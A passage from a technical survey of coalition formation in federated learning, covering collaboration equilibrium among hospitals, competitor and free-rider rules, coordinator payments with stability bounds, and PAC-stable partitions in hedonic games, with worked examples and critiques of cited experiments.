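No smaller part of the final group can split off without loss, because that part would have survived when a hospital outside it was dropped. Exact ties in accuracy are rare, but a hospital that tests its models on a few dozen patients often cannot tell which of two sets is better.

*Decentralized Dynamic Cooperation of Personalized Models for Federated Continual Learning* (2025) gives a weaker argument that an equilibrium exists. It lists the benefits of coalitions in a table and moves from one partition to the next by letting a blocking coalition form. It argues that an equilibrium must exist because there are only finitely many partitions, but the three-player cycle also has finitely many partitions, and its core is empty.

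### Estimating who needs whom

Training a model on every possible set of collaborators is expensive, so Cui and colleagues search among Pareto models, meaning models whose loss on one hospital's training data cannot fall without rising on another's. Each hospital gets a weight, the weights add up to one, and different weights lead to different Pareto models. The search has three steps:

1. Train a hypernetwork, a neural network that takes a list of weights and outputs the parameters of the corresponding Pareto model.
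2. For each hospital, adjust the weights by gradient descent to find the model that works best on records the hospital kept out of training.
3. Count the hospitals with non-zero weights as necessary collaborators.

If hospital 1's best weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, for example, it needs hospital 2 but not hospital 3. It gives some weight to hospital 2 because the model that best fits its own training records may do worse on new patients. It can ignore hospitals with zero weight because the full group can reach any trade-off between losses that a smaller group can.

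In practice the weights rarely reach exactly zero, so Cui and colleagues ignore those below a threshold. Changing the threshold can add or remove arrows and so change the coalitions. The hospitals also have to train together before anybody knows which of them should collaborate, and Cui and colleagues suggest that an impartial third party, such as an industry association, should run this stage.

The hypernetwork method needs a lot of communication. *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with five other ways of estimating how useful holders are to one another. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the hypernetwork method exchanged about 47,000 megabytes with the server and took 29 minutes to compute the weights. pFedGraph, which compares the holders' models directly, exchanged 240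 megabytes and took six seconds. In 22 tests where holders had different mixes of classes, pFedGraph had the best or joint best accuracy in 16 and the hypernetwork method in five. But pFedGraph revises its weights in every round of training, whereas a collaboration equilibrium needs a fixed graph before training starts.

### Experiments with collaboration equilibrium

Cui and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data for six holders, with the relationship between inputs and outcomes reversed for three of them. With 2,000 samples and small differences within each half, the method put each half in its own coalition. With 20,000 samples and larger differences, every holder trained alone. The estimated benefit graph matched the one they found by trying every set of collaborators. These results agree with Donahue and Kleinberg's threshold, under which more records and greater differences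 both favour training alone.

The next test used Adult, a set of census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One holder had about 500 people with doctorates and the other had more than 30,000 people without. The small holder's accuracy was 66.9% alone and 77.0% with the large holder's help. The large holder's accuracy was 83.5% alone and 82.8% with a personalised model from joint training. In equilibrium, both train alone. The large holder's best model from joint training cannot, by definition, be worse than the model it trains alone, so the 0.7-point drop is a search error.

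In an experiment on CIFAR-10, each of ten holders had photographs from two classes. Each holder needed all the others, so the equilibrium was the grand coalition, which reached 92.5% accuracy. Training alone gave 86.5%, a single averaged model gave 51.4%, and the best competing method gave 90.8%. The lead over that method is smaller than the variation between runs.

The test closest to the hospital example used eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from hospitals across the United States. Five hospitals had about 1,000 patients each and five had about 100, and the task was to predict which patients would die in hospital. The score is the probability, in percent, that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so random guessing scores 50. The method grouped the hospitals, numbered 1 to 10, into the coalitions {1,4},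 {10} and {2,3,5,6,7,8,9}.

| Hospital | Alone | One averaged model | Best personalised model with all ten | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 |
| 2 | 85.0 | 89.4 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 61.8 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 73.9 | 70.5 | 70.6 |
| 5 | 82.3 | 80.2 | 86.9 | 83.5 |
| 6 | 59.7 | 70.2 | 82.5 | 64.9 |
| 7 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 71.1 | 68.9 |
| 8 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
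| 9 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 76.2 | 61.9 |
| 10 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 70.0 |
| Average | 66.4 | 69.6 | 75.9 | 70.1 |

The hospitals lost most of their gains from personalised models when they split into coalitions. Hospital 10 lost 13 points because no other hospital needed its data, and hospital 6 lost 18. The hospitals' average score at equilibrium is only half a point higher than with a single averaged model, and five hospitals did better with the averaged model. One of the five is hospital 4, although its coalition is supposed to give it the best model it could get with any collaborators. A small hospital's test data include very few deaths, so a single patient can shift its score by several points.

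Better estimates of the benefit graph can improve the outcome considerably. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Voronoi-grid-based Pareto Front Learning and Its Application to Collaborative Federated Learning*, train the hypernetwork on weights that cover the possible combinations more evenly. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of collaboration equilibrium from 74.4% to 86.9% with two classes per holder, and from 47.1% to 58.4% with a less extreme split. The 74.4% is far below the 92.5% that Cui and colleagues reported for a similar split, so the results seem to depend heavily on how the method is implemented.

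### Partners who are also competitors

Two hospitals that compete for patients will not want their data to improve each other's models. In *FedCompetitors*, Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) apply the principle that the friend of my enemy is my enemy. They draw a second graph with an arrow wherever one holder actually helps another, and require that no chain of arrows leads from a holder to its competitor. If hospitals A and B compete, B may help hospital C only if C does not help A, directly or through other holders.

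A server goes through the holders in order of how useful they are to others. It assigns each one its most valuable helpers, skipping any that would create a forbidden chain. The number of steps grows at most as n⁴. Help can be one-way and there are no separate coalitions, so a small hospital can learn from a large one that gets nothing back.

In a test with eight artificial holders, four with 2,000 samples and four with 100, the small holders had errors between 0.78 and 0.87 alone. Their errors were between 1.14 and 1.23 under collaboration equilibrium, and between 0.13 and 0.15 with Tan and colleagues' method. But the method does not explain why a large hospital would agree to help for nothing.

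Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, keep the rule about competitors and add a rule against free riding, under which a holder may receive help if and only if it helps somebody. A holder's utility is the sum of the weights on the arrows from its partners, so the game is additively separable and has no negative values. Only the two rules prevent a grand coalition. Their method, FedEgoists, forms coalitions in three steps:

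1. Divide the holders into groups without competitors, each as large as possible. Such groups can overlap, in which case a holder has to go to one of them.
2. Split each group into the strongly connected components of its benefit graph.
3. Merge coalitions for as long as the merger helps somebody and breaks neither rule.

Step 3 merges coalitions in three situations, provided that no two of their members compete. The first is a loop in which each coalition helps the next, so everybody both gives and receives help, including any holder that was alone. The second is a chain that starts and ends with coalitions of at least two members and can include single holders in between. The third is a pair of coalitions, each with at least two members, where one helps the other.

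The last kind of merger lets a whole coalition free-ride. If hospitals 1 and 2 need each other, hospitals 3 and 4 need each other, and hospital 3 also benefits from hospital 1, FedEgoists puts all four together. Each hospital helps another, so the rule holds. But hospitals 1 and 2 gain nothing from the merger, so inner agreement would keep the pairs apart.

Chen and colleagues (2024) call the coalitions optimal because no set of them can merge to anybody's benefit without breaking a rule. This condition is weaker than core stability because it considers only mergers of whole coalitions. Suppose hospital 1 competes with hospitals 3 and 4, and hospital 2 competes with hospital 4. Hospitals 1 and 2 value each other at 1, as do hospitals 3 and 4, while hospitals 2 and 3 value each other at 5. The partition {1,2}, {3,4} is optimal in this sense because merging the two pairs would put competitors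 together. But hospitals 2 and 3 do not compete, and each would get 5 instead of 1 if they left to form a pair.

The first step can also be slow, because the number of largest possible groups without competitors can grow as 3^(n/3) for n holders. There can be 59,049 such groups for thirty holders and about 8 × 10¹⁵ for a hundred, the paper's intended maximum.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, each pair of the ten holders had a 5% to 40% probability of competing. FedEgoists had higher average accuracy than nine other methods in 19 of 20 settings. Training alone was the strongest of the nine in all 20 settings. With two classes per holder on CIFAR-10, FedEgoists beat training alone by only 0.3 to 2.1 points. The gain was larger with less extreme splits of the data, for example 66.6% compared with 61.6% at a competition probability of 20%. The other collaborative methods had to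 use the coalitions from step 2, without the mergers, so the comparison does not show how well they would do with the final coalitions.

On the eICU data, Chen and colleagues (2024) assumed that hospitals 2 and 5 compete, and that hospital 3 competes with hospitals 4 and 5. FedEgoists put hospitals 2 and 3 in one group and the other eight in another, and its average score was 74.8. The best of the nine other methods averaged 72.6, and training alone averaged 58.0. FedEgoists had the best score for six of the ten hospitals, but the scores varied widely, and hospital 3's had a standard deviation of 33 points.

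When Chen and colleagues (2025) used their improved benefit graph with FedEgoists on the same data, the average score rose to 79.8, but three hospitals' scores fell. Hospital 4's dropped from 84.4 to 75.4.

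## A coordinator that pays participants to stay in a group

In Cui and colleagues' experiment with intensive-care data, one small hospital trained alone because no other hospital needed its records, even though their records would have helped it a great deal. Payments could change such an outcome. Hasan studies a coordinator that trains the models, earns money from them and pays the data holders for taking part. The coordinator can influence which groups form by paying some combinations of hospitals more than others.

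*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) describes an earlier form of the idea. An outside party adds money to a group's earnings on condition that nobody leaves, and the cost of stability is the smallest sum that keeps everyone in the group. Suppose hospital 1 can earn 4 alone, hospital 2 can earn 0 alone, and together they can earn 2. Hospital 1 stays only if it gets at least 4, so the outside party must add 2. Hasan's coordinator has no outside money, so it must pay members out of the group's earnings.

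### Three corrections to the first version

Hasan (2021), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning*, presented the model at a workshop. The version of July 2026 corrects three faults.

In the 2021 version, the coordinator paid participants according to their groups but averaged everybody's parameters with its own into one shared model, so the division into groups had no effect on the model. In the 2026 version, each coalition trains its own model, so the model's quality depends on whose data went into it.

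Hasan also argued that if a merged group always earns at least as much as its parts did separately, every participant is best off in the grand coalition. This does not follow, because some members can receive less even when the total grows. If two hospitals earn 4 and 0 alone and 5 together, and they split the 5 equally, the first hospital gets 2.5 and would rather be alone. The later version omits this argument and the assumption that merging groups lowers the loss.

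The remaining fault is that the 2021 paper treated every Nash-stable partition as an optimum of the potential function. No participant can improve such a partition by moving alone, but several moving together might.

### Surplus, transfers and the budget

A coalition S produces a surplus

W(S) = B(S) − C₀(S) − (sum of dᵢ(S) over the members i).

B(S) is the money the coordinator expects to earn from the coalition's model. C₀(S) is what the coordinator spends on communication, training and running the service. dᵢ(S) is member i's own cost in computing, energy, delay and loss of privacy. The coordinator pays each member a transfer tᵢ(S), so the member's utility is tᵢ(S) − dᵢ(S). The coordinator's retained surplus is W(S) minus the sum of the members' utilities.

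Suppose two hospitals' model earns 12, the coordinator spends 3, and the hospitals' own costs are 1 and 2. The surplus is 6. If the coordinator pays them 3 and 4, each has a utility of 2, and the coordinator keeps 12 − 3 − 7 = 2.

A payment rule is weakly budget feasible if, in every possible coalition, the members' utilities add up to at most the coalition's surplus. The coordinator then never loses money, whichever coalitions form. The coordinator admits only participants whose surplus on their own is not negative, and the model sets the utility of a participant who is alone to 0.

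Participants here care only about money and costs. A hospital that uses the model for its own patients would also care how good the model is, and a consortium that owns its model would have to divide the benefit B(S) itself. Hasan's baseline model does not cover these cases.

### Paying for pairs

The coordinator sets a value vᵢⱼ for each pair of participants. When i and j are in the same coalition, each gets vᵢⱼ on top of its costs, or loses that amount if vᵢⱼ is negative. Each pair therefore uses 2vᵢⱼ of the coalition's surplus, and the rule is weakly budget feasible if twice the sum of a coalition's pair values never exceeds its surplus.

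The participants now play a symmetric additively separable game, which has a potential function equal to half of their total utility. A Nash-stable partition therefore exists, and participants always reach one by moving one at a time to groups they prefer. If groups can refuse newcomers, they admit a participant exactly when none of its pair values with the members is negative, and the moves end at an individually stable partition. These guarantees do not cover several participants leaving together.

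If the coordinator can set the values as low as it likes, it can stabilise almost any partition by setting the value of every pair inside the chosen groups to 0 and imposing a large charge on every other pair. Nobody can then gain by moving, alone or with others, and the coordinator can afford this rule as long as no part of a chosen group has a negative surplus. But participants get nothing beyond their costs, and the coordinator must already know which partition it wants.

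Hasan therefore puts lower and upper bounds on each pair value. Some set of values within the bounds is affordable exactly when the lowest permitted values are, because higher values use up more of the surplus. If the lower bound is 0, the condition is that no coalition has a negative surplus. Paying everyone 0 is then affordable, but it gives participants no reason to prefer one group to another.

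Checking affordability directly means comparing payments with surplus for every possible coalition. A faster check is possible when the pair values are not negative and the surplus has diminishing returns, meaning that a newcomer adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. A known algorithm can then find the coalition with the least retained surplus in polynomial time, provided it can look up any coalition's surplus. Diminishing returns are plausible when hospitals hold similar records, but less so when a third hospital supplies records of the one kind of patient that the first two lack, which is when collaboration matters most.

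### Rules that pay out the whole surplus

Pair values can rarely add up to exactly the surplus of every coalition. Three hospitals have three pair values, which must match the surpluses of four coalitions of two or more members. Ten hospitals have 45 pair values and 1,013 such coalitions.

Payments for larger subgroups remove this obstacle. Suksompong shows that the potential argument still works if the coordinator pays for every subgroup inside a coalition, not just every pair, and pays each member of a subgroup the same amount. The coordinator can match every surplus exactly by setting the payments for single participants first and working up to larger subgroups. Each member then gets its Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the group.

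The same conclusion follows from Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*. In their model, players choose resources and divide what each resource earns. A hedonic game fits this model if each group is treated as a resource. Shapley shares always pay out the whole surplus and produce a potential game. If two hospitals earn 4 and 0 alone and 5 together, their Shapley shares are 4.5 and 0.5, so both want to join. If they earn only 2 together, their shares are 3 and −1, so both stay apart.

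Shapley shares may still lead to a poor partition. Suppose three identical hospitals earn 0 alone, a total of 2 in any pair and a total of 1.5 as a group of three. If two of them form a pair, the third gains by joining, since its share rises from 0 to 0.5. No hospital then gains by leaving. The group of three is therefore the only Nash-stable partition, although a pair and a single hospital would earn more in total.

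Pair values can prevent this. If v₁₂ = 1 and the other two values are −0.125, hospital 3 would lose 0.25 by joining the pair, so it stays alone and the total surplus is 2. The coordinator can afford every coalition's payments, but it has to treat hospital 3 differently from hospitals 1 and 2, even though all three are identical.

Another rule pays each member what the group would lose without it. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that the potential then equals the total surplus, so the partition with the largest surplus is always Nash-stable. However, the payments can add up to more than the group earns. If two hospitals earn 4 and 0 alone and 5 together, the rule pays them 5 and 1, for a total of 6.

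### How much stability can cost

The welfare of a partition is the total surplus of its coalitions. Under pair payments, welfare is twice the potential plus the surplus the coordinator keeps. Hasan uses this identity to bound the welfare loss from stability.

Let A be the partition with the highest potential, which is Nash-stable, and let B be the one with the highest welfare. The potential of A is at least that of B, so the participants' total utility is at least as high in A. The coordinator retains a nonnegative amount in A. The welfare of B therefore exceeds that of A by at most the amount the coordinator retains in B.

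The loss can come close to this limit, for example with three hospitals. Let v₁₂ = 5 and v₁₃ = v₂₃ = 1. Hospitals 1 and 2 earn nothing alone, hospital 3 earns 10 alone, the pair {1,2} earns 10, each of the other pairs earns 2, and all three together earn 14.

| Partition | Utilities | Retained by the coordinator | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3} | 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 20 |
| {1,2,3} | 6, 6, 2 | 0 | 14 |

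The first partition is the best, but the coordinator keeps all of the 10 that hospital 3 earns alone, so hospital 3 joins the pair for a utility of 2. The grand coalition is the only Nash-stable partition. If v₁₃ and v₂₃ shrink towards 0 and the surpluses of the coalitions that contain those pairs shrink accordingly, the loss approaches 10, which is all that the coordinator keeps in the best partition.

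The price of stability is the welfare of the best partition divided by that of the best stable partition. If the coordinator keeps a share δ < 1 of the welfare in the best partition, the price of stability is at most 1/(1 − δ), which is 2 when δ is one half.

If nothing limits what the coordinator retains, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose two hospitals earn 0.5 each alone and 100 together, and the coordinator sets v₁₂ = −1. This rule is weakly budget feasible, because budget feasibility only caps what the participants get. The hospitals stay apart and earn 1 in total. A coordinator might set such a value if it misjudged the pair, though no sensible one would do so on purpose.

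If the payments exactly use up every coalition's surplus, welfare is twice the potential and the best partition is Nash-stable, but the participants may still get stuck in a worse one. Suppose four hospitals receive such payments, with v₁₂ = v₃₄ = 3 and a value of −1 for each of the other four pairs. In the pairs {1,2} and {3,4}, each hospital gets 3 and welfare is 12, while in the grand coalition each gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and welfare is 4. The grand coalition is still Nash-stable because a hospital can only leave alone, and would then get 0. If two hospitals could leave together, hospitals 1 and 2 would do so and each get 3.

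### The link to correlation clustering

The coordinator could avoid such traps by computing the partition with the highest potential and starting everyone there. This is the same problem as correlation clustering, in which some pairs of items are marked as belonging together (positive) and others as belonging apart (negative), each with a weight. The aim is to maximise agreement, the total weight of positive pairs inside groups and negative pairs in different groups. For any partition, agreement equals the potential plus a constant C, the sum of the absolute values of all negative pairs, so the same partitions maximise both. *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, 2010) had already used this link to show that maximising total utility is NP-hard even with symmetric values.

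Fast algorithms can come fairly close to the best agreement. García-Soriano and Miyauchi (2026), in *Hermite Brings a Laptop*, guarantee 0.7818 of the maximum, the first improvement on 0.7666 in two decades. Their algorithm gives each item a vector, so that items that belong together point in similar directions. It then draws four random vectors and groups each item with the random vector it matches best. It repeats this with five random vectors and keeps the better result. They also show that if the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven assumption behind many such results, is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 0.802.

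A partition can reach a large share of the maximum agreement but a much smaller share of the maximum welfare. In the game with four hospitals, C is 4 and the maximum agreement is 10. The grand coalition has an agreement of 6, which is 60% of the maximum, but only a third of the maximum welfare. If every hospital stays alone, the agreement is 4 and the welfare is zero.

The participants' total utility is much harder to approximate. Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025), in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of the maximum that grows almost as fast as the number of players. This holds even if every pair value is 1, 0 or a fixed negative number. The hard cases in their proof rely on negative values. If all the values add up to at least 0, a randomised algorithm comes within a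 factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of players.

Hasan combines an approximation algorithm with single moves. The algorithm first finds a partition with at least a share α of the best agreement, and participants then move until nobody gains. Each move raises the agreement, so the final partition keeps the guarantee. Its welfare is at least

α · (best welfare − surplus retained in the best partition) − 2(1 − α) · C.

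In the game with four hospitals, the grand coalition meets this lower bound exactly, since 0.6 · 12 − 2 · 0.4 · 4 = 4. With α = 0.7818, the lower bound is 7.6 out of 12. The moves can still take exponentially long.

### An experiment with four participants

Hasan tested the payments on the CIFAR-10 photographs in five instances. Each instance had four participants, who held 800 to 3,200 photographs each, with different mixes of classes. Participants' updates failed to arrive between 5% and 40% of the time. Four participants can form 15 coalitions, and Hasan trained a model for each one 25 times in every instance, for a total of 1,875 runs. Hasan used five of the 25 runs to set the payments and the other 20 to check them.

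A coalition's benefit was its number of members, multiplied by a price and by how far its model's accuracy exceeded the 10% expected from random guessing. The payments for each pair depended on how much training together improved the two participants' accuracy on held-out data. There were 15 possible partitions, so a computer could check all of them for stability and find the best one.

| Method | Mean welfare over five instances |
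|---|---|
| Best partition | 20.721 |
| Pair payments, followed by single moves | 20.721 |
| Everyone trains alone | 20.117 |
| Two clusters chosen by a standard clustering method | 18.233 |
| One model for all four | 15.259 |

The pair payments led to the best partition in all five instances, in at most four moves. But in three of them, nobody collaborated in the best partition. In the other two, one pair trained together and the other two participants stayed alone. All of the advantage over training alone therefore comes from two pairs, which raised welfare by about 1.5 on average in their instances. The experiment mostly shows that the payments do not push participants into groups that would harm them. It gives little evidence that the payments can hold a large and productive group together.

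The coordinator also kept the whole surplus in the three instances without collaboration, because participants who work alone have a utility of 0 by definition. In the other two instances it kept 92% and 96%. The general guarantee is very weak at such shares, since a retained share of 96% allows a price of stability of 25 or more, while the actual value was 1.

Hasan also tried raising the upper limits on positive pair values fifty-fold. This reduced the retained shares in the two instances with a pair to 52% and 54%. In one of them, the participants settled on a worse partition, with a price of stability of 1.183. When Hasan checked the payments against the 20 other runs, the payments to the pair exceeded its surplus by about 1 in both instances, because a coordinator that pays out almost everything has little margin for errors in its estimates.

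Requiring stability reduced welfare more in a second setting, the lean calibration, in which accuracy earned only a fifth as much while costs stayed the same. In two of the five instances, one participant had a negative surplus even alone, so the method did not apply. In the other three, the prices of stability were 1.291, 1.225 and 1.038, the highest of which corresponds to losing 22.5% of the best welfare. In the best partitions of these three instances, the coordinator would have kept more than the entire surplus. The participants' utilities would then have had a negative sum, so at least one participant would have left to work alone.

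### Why equal division failed

Hasan also tested a simpler rule that divides each coalition's surplus equally among its members. Under this rule, three of the five instances had no Nash-stable partition, and participants who kept making improving moves cycled through the same partitions.

This can happen with the two hospitals that earn 4 and 0 alone and a total of 2 together, or 1 each. Hospital 2 wants to join hospital 1, which would rather leave and get 4, so this is the pursuit game. However, the partition that keeps them apart is core-stable and has the highest welfare.

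Under equal division, a core-stable partition always exists because all members of a group get the same payoff (the common ranking property). Caskurlu and Kizilkaya (2022), in *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*, prove that every game with this property has a partition that is core-stable, individually stable and Pareto-optimal. They compare partitions by listing all players' payoffs from highest to lowest. Whenever a blocking group forms, or a player joins a group that accepts it, the new list is higher in dictionary order, so a partition with the highest list is both core-stable and individually stable.

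Equal division would therefore have had a stable partition in all five instances if groups could refuse newcomers, as a hospital consortium can. Its real weakness is low welfare. Suppose thirty hospitals earn 30 together, hospital 1 earns 1.01 alone, and every other group earns nothing. Hospital 1 leaves because its equal share is only 1, and the total falls from 30 to 1.01. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that the total can fall by a factor equal to the number of players but no further. A coordinator that could pay hospital 1 slightly more than its equal share would avoid this loss.

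The comparison also favours pair payments in another way. Under equal division, a participant alone keeps its own surplus, while under pair payments it gets 0. This difference gives weak participants a reason to follow strong ones only under equal division. A closer comparison would be an older rule of Hasan and colleagues, which gives each member what it earns alone plus an equal share of the group's gain over working separately. Two hospitals that earn 4 and 0 alone and 2 together would each lose 1 by joining, so they would stay apart. This rule always has a Nash-stable partition for two or three players, but not for four. In their counterexample, each member's gain is as follows:

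| Group | Gain of each member |
|---|---|
| {1,3} | 0.45 |
| {1,4} | 0.435 |
| {1,2} | 0.43 |
| {1,3,4}, {1,2,3} or {1,2,4} | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| any other group of two or more | negative |

Every other hospital wants to be with hospital 1. If hospital 1 pairs with hospital 3, hospital 2 joins them for a gain of 0.09. Hospital 1's gain then drops to 0.09 as well, and it leaves to join hospital 4, where hospital 2 or 3 can follow it.

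### Estimates, scale and private information

The calculations are exact, but they use estimated coalition values. When Hasan resampled the training runs at random, the same partition came out best in 69% to 100% of the samples, depending on the instance. In the lean calibration, the range was only 29.5% to 55%, so it is uncertain which partition was best.

The sign of a pair value matters most, because it determines whether a group admits a newcomer. Estimates from five training runs had the same sign as those from the 20 other runs for 27 of the 30 pairs. Checking whether two participants' gradients point in similar directions takes less computation, but it gave the right sign for only 18 pairs, and all 12 errors rated a harmful pair as helpful.

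Training every coalition quickly becomes impractical as the number of participants grows. With four participants, it took about two hours of computing per instance. At the same pace, training the 1,023 coalitions of ten participants would take more than five days, and thirty participants would take about 16,000 years. A larger system would have to estimate the surplus of most coalitions without training them, which the experiment does not test.

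The model also assumes that the coordinator knows every participant's costs. A transfer covers a participant's costs plus its pair payments, so a hospital that reports costs of 3 when they are really 1 could receive 2 too much. Hasan therefore describes the model as a way to allocate incentives and form coalitions, not as a mechanism that gives participants a reason to report honestly.

### Groups that bid against each other

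Private costs play a larger role in *DualGFL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025), a method that combines coalitions with an auction. In each round of training, clients form groups around edge servers, which pass updates on to a central server. Each group then bids to take part, stating a price, the quality of its data and the bandwidth it needs. The central server picks the winners, trains a single model with them and pays them. A client's utility is its share of the group's expected earnings, in proportion to its data, minus its costs.

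DualGFL looks for a Pareto-optimal partition, which need not be stable. In the pursuit game, the pair is Pareto-optimal because separating it would harm player 2, but player 1 still wants to leave. A Pareto-optimal partition can also leave some players worse off than they would be alone. Aziz and colleagues show that in additively separable games without zero values, a Pareto-optimal partition is easy to find by letting players choose their favourite partners in turn. Finding one that leaves nobody worse off than alone is NP-hard. DualGFL assumes that clients are never worse off in a group than alone, whereas under Hasan's pair payments this follows from Nash stability.

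In tests with 50 and 1,000 clients, the average client utility was 3.8 to 12.5 times as high as with ordinary federated averaging. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.2%. Because new groups form in every round, the tests do not show whether any of them would last.

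## Groups whose members must learn what each partner is worth

Hasan could train a model for every coalition because there were only four participants. Thirty hospitals could form more than a billion coalitions, too many to train a model for each. Some researchers instead take a sample of coalitions with known values and look for a partition that few other coalitions would block. Others let the players form groups, observe the results and regroup.

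### Stability against a random coalition

Suppose a coordinator wants to test a proposed partition of thirty hospitals. It draws coalitions at random, trains a model for each, and checks whether the coalition blocks the partition, meaning that all its members would prefer it to their assigned groups. If a random coalition has at least a 5% chance of blocking, the probability that 59 draws include no blocking coalition is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%. So if none of the 59 coalitions blocks, the coordinator can be 95% confident that the chance is below 5%. This test works in any hedonic game, but the coordinator must also train a model for each group in the partition.

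In *Learning Hedonic Games*, Sliwinski and Zick (2017) turn this idea into a notion of stability called PAC stability, after the "probably approximately correct" model of machine learning. A partition is ε-PAC-stable under a probability distribution D over coalitions if a coalition drawn from D blocks it with probability below ε.

An algorithm stabilises a class of games if, given a sample of coalitions from a distribution D and each member's utility, it returns an ε-PAC-stable partition or correctly reports that the core is empty, with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold for every game in the class, every D, and every error ε and failure probability δ. The number of samples may grow only polynomially in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

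Choosing a partition after seeing the sample takes more draws, because a bad partition may go unblocked by chance. Thirty hospitals can be partitioned in about 8.5 × 10²³ ways. The probability that at least one bad partition goes unblocked in m draws is at most that number times 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5% at m = 1,133. With a sample of that size, any partition that no sampled coalition blocks is therefore very probably good enough.

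Such a partition is hard to find because its groups may not be in the sample, so their values may be unknown. Sliwinski and Zick show that learning the game approximately and then solving it works if the learned values of the groups in the solution are never too high.

### Which classes of game can be stabilised

The ring of five hospitals shows how this can fail in additively separable games. Suppose the sample contains only the five pairs of neighbours. If every unseen value is −4, the core is empty because every partition has a pair of neighbours that blocks it. If no unseen value is negative, the grand coalition is core-stable. The sample is the same in both cases, so an algorithm that gives the right answer in one must give the wrong answer in the other.

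In *PAC Learning and Stabilizing Hedonic Games*, Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues added several classes of games to Sliwinski and Zick's list. In the table below, a game's values are learnable if a sample of coalitions is enough to predict the value of most new coalitions from the same distribution.

| Class | Learnable? | Stabilisable? |
|---|---|---|
| Additively separable | yes | no |
| Friends and enemies, both kinds | yes | yes |
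| Fractional | yes | no |
| Anonymous | yes | no, even with single-peaked preferences |
| Judged by the worst member | yes | no |
| Judged by the best member, then by smaller size | yes | yes, if values reveal enough |
| Top-responsive | no | yes, if values reveal enough |
| Bottom-responsive | no | yes, if players know their value alone |

Top-responsive games are stabilisable because the top covering algorithm needs only each player's best set. In the model of Cui and colleagues, suppose hospital 1's highest accuracy in the sample is 90%, which it reaches in both {1,2,3,5} and {1,2,4}. If hospital 1 has a unique best set, both coalitions contain that set, and so does their overlap, {1,2}. The algorithm uses such overlaps in place of the true best sets.

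Values "reveal enough" when a player can tell from them which of two coalitions contains the better best set. This condition is hard to meet when test results are noisy. Sliwinski and Zick's sample is also very large, at about 465 million coalitions for thirty hospitals with ε and δ at 5%, almost half of all possible coalitions. The proof draws a fresh sample at every step, but reusing one sample already gives a partition that no sampled coalition blocks, so 1,133 coalitions are enough.

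For bottom-responsive games, Fioravanti and colleagues discard every sampled coalition in which some member would rather be alone. They then repeatedly pick the remaining coalition with the most unassigned members and put those members in a group. In these games, any part of an acceptable group is acceptable, and a player likes the larger of two acceptable groups at least as much as the smaller. No sampled coalition blocks the result, because the first of its members to get a group got one at least as large as that coalition.

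Sampling more evenly makes some further games stabilisable. Fioravanti and colleagues prove this for games in which players judge a group by its worst member, if no coalition is more than a fixed number of times as likely to be drawn as another. Under uniform sampling, a random coalition contains any given partner half the time, so it avoids a hospital's five least favourite partners only once in 32 draws on average. A hospital whose group includes none of its worst few partners therefore rarely prefers the coalition drawn. Sampling evenly does not help if every algorithm for finding a core-stable partition takes longer than any polynomial in 2ⁿ.

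### Hospitals linked by a network without loops

Igarashi, Sliwinski and Zick (2019), in *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions*, return to games in which only connected groups in a network can form. If the network is a forest (it has no loops), the game is stabilisable whatever the players' preferences.

The algorithm picks a player as the root of each tree and works from the outermost players towards it:

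1. For each player i, consider the sampled coalitions that are connected and in which i is the member closest to the root.
2. Keep those that every other member likes at least as much as the coalition already noted for it.
3. Note the one that i likes best, or i alone if that is better.
4. Once the root has a coalition, form it, and do the same for the players just below it, down to the outermost ones.

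Suppose hospital 2 has data agreements with hospitals 1 and 3, but those two have none with each other, and the preferences are those of the three-player cycle. With hospital 2 as the root, hospitals 1 and 3 start alone. If the sample contains {2,3}, hospital 2 chooses it and hospital 3 agrees. If the sample contains {1,2} but not {2,3}, the algorithm forms {1,2}. Then {2,3} blocks the result, but if {2,3} was likely to be drawn, it would probably have been in the sample.

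The proof uses (n/ε) log(n/δ) samples, or 3,839 for thirty hospitals with both parameters at 5%. Hospitals in a line have so few connected groups that one could train a model for every one. The method is more useful for a network with one university hospital at the centre, where the number of connected groups grows exponentially with the number of hospitals. Finding an exactly core-stable partition on such a network is computationally hard, but finding a PAC-stable one is not. The algorithm needs only the players' rankings of the sampled coalitions, and it can work without being given the forest.

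A single loop of agreements is enough to break the guarantee. If the third agreement exists and the sample contains only the three pairs, the game may be the three-player cycle, whose core is empty. It may also be a game in which everyone likes the unseen grand coalition best, and then that coalition is core-stable.

### Allowing a small share of coalitions to block

Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023), in *ε-fractional core stability in Hedonic Games*, mostly draw coalitions uniformly, so ε is the share of all coalitions that are allowed to block. Their proofs rely on players who would gain from very few coalitions. If a partition has g such players, a random coalition avoids all of them with probability 2⁻ᵍ, so only a small share of coalitions can block when g is large.

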